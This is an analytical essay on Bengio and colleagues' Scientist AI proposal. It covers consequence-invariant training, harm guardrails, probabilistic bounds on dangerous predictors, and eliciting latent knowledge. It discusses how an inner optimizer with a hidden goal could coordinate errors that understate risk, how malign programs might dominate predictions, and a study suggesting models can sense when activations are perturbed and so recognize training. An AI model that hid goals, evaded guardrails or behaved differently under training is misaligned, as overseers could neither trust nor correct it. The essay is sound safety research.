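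The minimum is unique only for questions whose assumptions are possible. The probability of y given x is the probability of both x and y divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and every answer has the same loss. A hidden process in the network could then choose answers that influence people, so developers would have to reject questions with inconsistent assumptions.

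A measured loss of zero can also be misleading. Suppose the network gives the first two theories probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and never generates the third. The probabilities of the theories it generates are still in the right ratio, so measuring the loss on its own samples reveals no error. If only the third theory predicts that a new chemical will explode, the network's estimate of the risk is zero instead of 10 percent. Bengio had called missing theories the "really serious danger" in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. One remedy is to sample theories more widely than the network would. Another is to supply every published theory, so that the predictor can miss only unpublished ones.

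### Training without rewards for consequences

Because a forecast can change what happens, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which nothing in the loss, the weight updates or the choice of which version to keep depends on the effects of using the predictor's answers. The predictor can learn to forecast those effects, but training never favours a version for the outcomes its answers would bring about. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions by how well their forecasts turned out after release.

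The formal definition uses symmetries between futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between ¼ and ¾, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor steering the number toward 10 could forecast ¾ whenever the number is below 10 and ¼ whenever it is above.

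Up and down are mirror images here, so any consequence-invariant predictor must give upward moves at 5 and at −5 probabilities that add up to 1. The steering predictor's probabilities add up to 1.5, so the definition excludes steering toward 10. It still allows steering toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A partly trained predictor will almost certainly lack it, because its errors are uneven, so they require only that training treat mirror-image predictors alike. They acknowledge that this requirement is strong and hard to test from outside.

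Some questions still have several self-consistent answers, like the bank-failure forecast that could be accurate at either 10 or 99 percent. The predictor estimates the chance of failure given each possible published forecast, and each of these estimates has one correct value. The scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor, then chooses which forecast to publish. It must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the self-consistent forecast with the lower risk of harm.

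### Safety at the exact minimum

The 2026 paper requires a loss that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other set of answers. If two predictors reached zero loss, their weights could differ, but they would give the same answer to every permitted question, so a goal hidden in the weights could not affect those answers.

Correct answers may still be dangerous to release, so a guardrail checks each one first. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if the system withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by α or more. An answer that raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

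Small increases in risk can accumulate. A thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 could together raise them by 10, taking the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 69 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore add an assumption, called guardrail adequacy, that under the exact posterior all the released answers together raise the log-odds of harm by at most A, a limit the designers choose. This does not follow from the check on individual answers, and developers would have to establish it for each type of harm and each use of the system.

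The paper concludes that the deployed system approaches a safe one if the guardrail is adequate and the predictor approaches the posterior. This requires the guardrail to have some margin, because a tiny error in the predictor can decide whether the system releases an answer whose effect is exactly α. The conclusion also applies only in the limit of training. Developers will always deploy a predictor that falls short of that limit, and some of the predictors produced along the way might be dangerous.

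### A bound at every step of training

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than A, as judged by the exact posterior. They group predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, as they are at the start of training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share in any band. Their theorem states that, at every step,

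probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because the dangerous share in any band that training might have reached was at most R_shell under random weights, and training multiplied it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the average over bands.

If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 10⁶, the bound would be 10⁻⁶. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured either quantity.

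Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies pass through the guardrail. To harm 100 initially healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

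An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, treating the gap between the predictor and the posterior as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose 10,000 of a million questions concern the harm, and every direction is equally likely. Then, on average, 1 percent of the squared error falls on the harm questions. If a predictor can be dangerous only if at least 2 percent of its squared error falls on those questions, the share of dangerous predictors is below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ by the paper's formula.

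### How much the condition on C_bad assumes

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is algebraic given the condition on C_bad. The inequality would hold even for a training process designed to produce dangerous predictors. With R_shell at 10⁻¹², such a process would have a C_bad of at least 10¹², so the bound would be at least 1 and offer no protection. The theorem therefore provides assurance only if someone can show that C_bad is small, which is most of what the safety argument was meant to establish.

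They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing toward harm. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident, through features it responds to, such as gradients and curvature.

Such an accident could have a large effect. Suppose one predictor in a million within a band has unusually small weights, all the dangerous predictors are among them, and training produces only predictors with small weights. The share of dangerous predictors then rises a millionfold, even though nothing in training refers to harm. Experiments on image classifiers show that training can strongly favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well, but not whether the favoured functions would be more or less dangerous in a predictor like this one.

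The appendix writes the bound for a single band as

e^(K + M + ln N − dΨ).

Here K measures how well the features visible to training pick out dangerous predictors, M measures how far random initialization departs from an even spread, and N is the number of patterns of error that could cause the harm. The last term, dΨ, measures how rare each pattern is, where d is roughly the number of possible questions. Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow with the number of errors the harm requires, and that number is much smaller than d. They suggest testing whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state can show which predictors belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set, but they report no such test.

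R_shell is also hard to measure in the low-loss bands where a trained predictor would end up. A network with random weights almost never has a low loss, so sampling starting weights gives little information about those bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for estimating how many states a system has at each energy level might help. A deliberate search could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove the claim.

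### Coordinated errors from a single cause

One objection is that training might produce an inner optimizer with its own goal. This optimizer could keep the loss low while understating the risk of harm only on questions that matter to its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound covers this case because a predictor is classed as dangerous by its errors, whatever caused them.

The reply is right about the definition, but it makes a small R_shell harder to defend. A single inner optimizer could produce thousands of coordinated errors, and so could an ordinary misconception. If one predictor in 100 within a band treated gradual flattery as harmless, and this was enough to cause all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, R_shell would be at least 0.01. Neural networks use the same weights for many similar questions, so errors with a common cause are likely. According to the appendix, dangerous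 predictors may be much less rare if the errors that cause the harm lie along directions that many low-loss predictors share.

Coordinated errors need not raise the loss much either. The paper requires training to give a minimum total weight to questions about harm. Suppose that weight is 1 percent, spread evenly over a billion questions. If ten thousand wrong answers each add 5 nats of loss, the average loss would rise by only half a millionth of a nat. Bengio and colleagues describe coordinated deception as "high-loss" behaviour at one point, but their theorem does not establish this. The theorem relies on such predictors being rare in every loss band, including the lowest.

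They also argue that a predictor with a false picture of harm would contradict itself across paraphrases and related statements, which the loss penalizes. This argument seems stronger against a clumsy deception than against a simple, consistent misconception.

### Whether a network can represent the posterior

Scientist AI involves two hypothesis classes, one of theories and one of functions that the network can compute. Theories can be computer programs of any length, so Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one is correct. The network is finite, and the exact posterior is almost certainly outside its class. For example, arithmetic determines whether the smaller prime factor of RSA-2048 ends in 3, so the posterior probability that it does is 0 or 1. A predictor that cannot factor the number should be unsure, but then its loss is above zero.

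The paper requires a unique minimum over all possible sets of answers. If no network in the class can represent the posterior, several networks could tie for the lowest loss in the class while giving different answers, which would bring back some of the freedom the proposal is meant to remove. The theorem with C_bad and R_shell avoids this problem because it applies at any loss, but the result about safety in the limit doesn't avoid it.

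Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor only has to avoid being confidently wrong. In one version of their definition, a failure occurs when the predictor puts a risk below 1 percent and the posterior puts it above 2 percent. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. The proof assumes that training converges to the posterior on almost all of those questions, so it gives no independent reason to expect convergence. Gradient descent can fail to find a function in feasible time even when a small network could compute it, as happens with parity. For errors that remain, Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins and withholding an answer when the predictor is unsure.

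### Whether the posterior is right about harm

Even the exact posterior can be wrong if the data contain too little information about a hazard. The 2026 theorem would not reveal this mistake, because its definition of a dangerous predictor relies on the same posterior. If the posterior wrongly rates a chemical as harmless, a predictor that agrees with it counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open.

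An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), does address the true risk. It assumes access to exact posterior probabilities and studies a guardrail that estimates risk using the most cautious of the plausible theories. If examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory, and in the limit the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

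Another of their bounds holds even when the examples are not independent. It relies on the true theory being unlikely ever to lose most of its probability. If the true theory has prior w, the chance that its posterior ever falls to δw or below is at most δ. With w = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, its posterior stays above 0.00005 forever with at least 95 percent probability. Suppose a guardrail blocks an action whenever any theory with a posterior above 0.00005 predicts a risk over the limit. With at least 95 percent probability, it never allows an action whose true risk exceeds that limit. Fewer than 20,000 theories can have posteriors above 0.00005 at once.

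The drawback is excessive caution, since a false theory with a posterior of 0.0001 can block a useful action. The 2026 guardrail averages over theories instead. If such a theory predicts certain disaster and the background risk is 1 percent, the log-odds of disaster rise by only about 0.01, and the guardrail would probably release the answer.

The bound on the true risk fails if the true theory has a prior of zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned critique, argues that the result is therefore circular, because checking that the class contains an adequate theory of the world is as hard as the original safety problem. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the critique under its rule against work written with language models, so it has no authority of its own, but the bound does depend on realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true theory.

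A developer can include every computer program in the hypothesis class without first checking which one is right, so the charge of circularity goes too far. But a very large class weakens the guarantee. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. To get the same 95 percent guarantee from the prior alone, the guardrail would have to check theories with posteriors as low as 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, and some of them would predict disaster from almost anything. Data can raise the true theory's probability, but the developer would need some way to know that it had.

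In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a co-author agrees that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle. The post includes an announcement by Bengio that lists open problems, among them excessive caution, the computation needed to search for a cautious theory, and agents that learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

Another worry is that if the prior favours short programs, a malign program could dominate the predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that people could find such a program by questioning the predictor, and that if the posterior included a malicious agent, the predictor would predict the agent's harms, which would make the guardrail stricter. Their reply does not cover a malign program that predicts no harm.

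### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally instead of what people would say or believe. Scientist AI addresses it by giving questions about facts a different form from questions about claims, so users can ask whether a drug is safe rather than whether an expert would say it is.

The difference in form does not guarantee that the predictor learns the difference in meaning. It might treat "the drug is safe" as meaning that experts would conclude the drug is safe. This interpretation explains most of the same papers, but it gives wrong answers when all the experts are mistaken, which is when an independent answer would be most valuable.

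Bengio and colleagues expect direct measurements to favour the intended reading. The drug's true safety explains the patient records and laboratory results in addition to the papers, so a theory that uses it can be shorter. They call this an assumption and propose tests, such as asking about the same claim in both forms and checking that the answers stay consistent under translation and paraphrase. The uniqueness of the minimum does not protect against a misreading that becomes part of the posterior, because the misreading would survive perfect training.

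The Explainer adds protection because it has to state the hypotheses behind an answer in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them. A plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion would make those probabilities inconsistent and raise the loss. But the network could hold information it cannot put into words, and the authors acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK. A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the aim as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This could be enough for a guardrail if the predictor expresses uncertainty about a danger it cannot describe instead of calling the action safe.

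### Exclusions and evidence so far

The safety argument covers only harm that originates in the predictor. It excludes misuse of accurate answers, and honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also excludes adversarial questions, priors or datasets designed to cause harm, and interactions between several predictors.

Agents built on the predictor need a separate safety case. The scaffold could use the predictor to check an untrusted agent's proposed actions, or to plan actions itself, and the whole system would then pursue goals even if the predictor did not. Bengio and colleagues want those goals to appear in code that people can inspect. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The theorem does not refute this objection, because it applies only to the predictor.

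There is still little experimental evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* includes simulations that agree with its theory, but only on toy problems where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The one experimental study that LawZero describes on its research page, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, does not train a Scientist AI predictor. In language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, they switched off some internal activations or added noise to them during one sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since some developers switch off activations at random during training, a model might use such cues to recognize that it is being trained.

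The 2026 paper reports no trained predictor either. Its design rules out starting from a pretrained language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues still suggest fine-tuning one on contextualized data with the new loss, as an early test of whether the method improves safety and accuracy.
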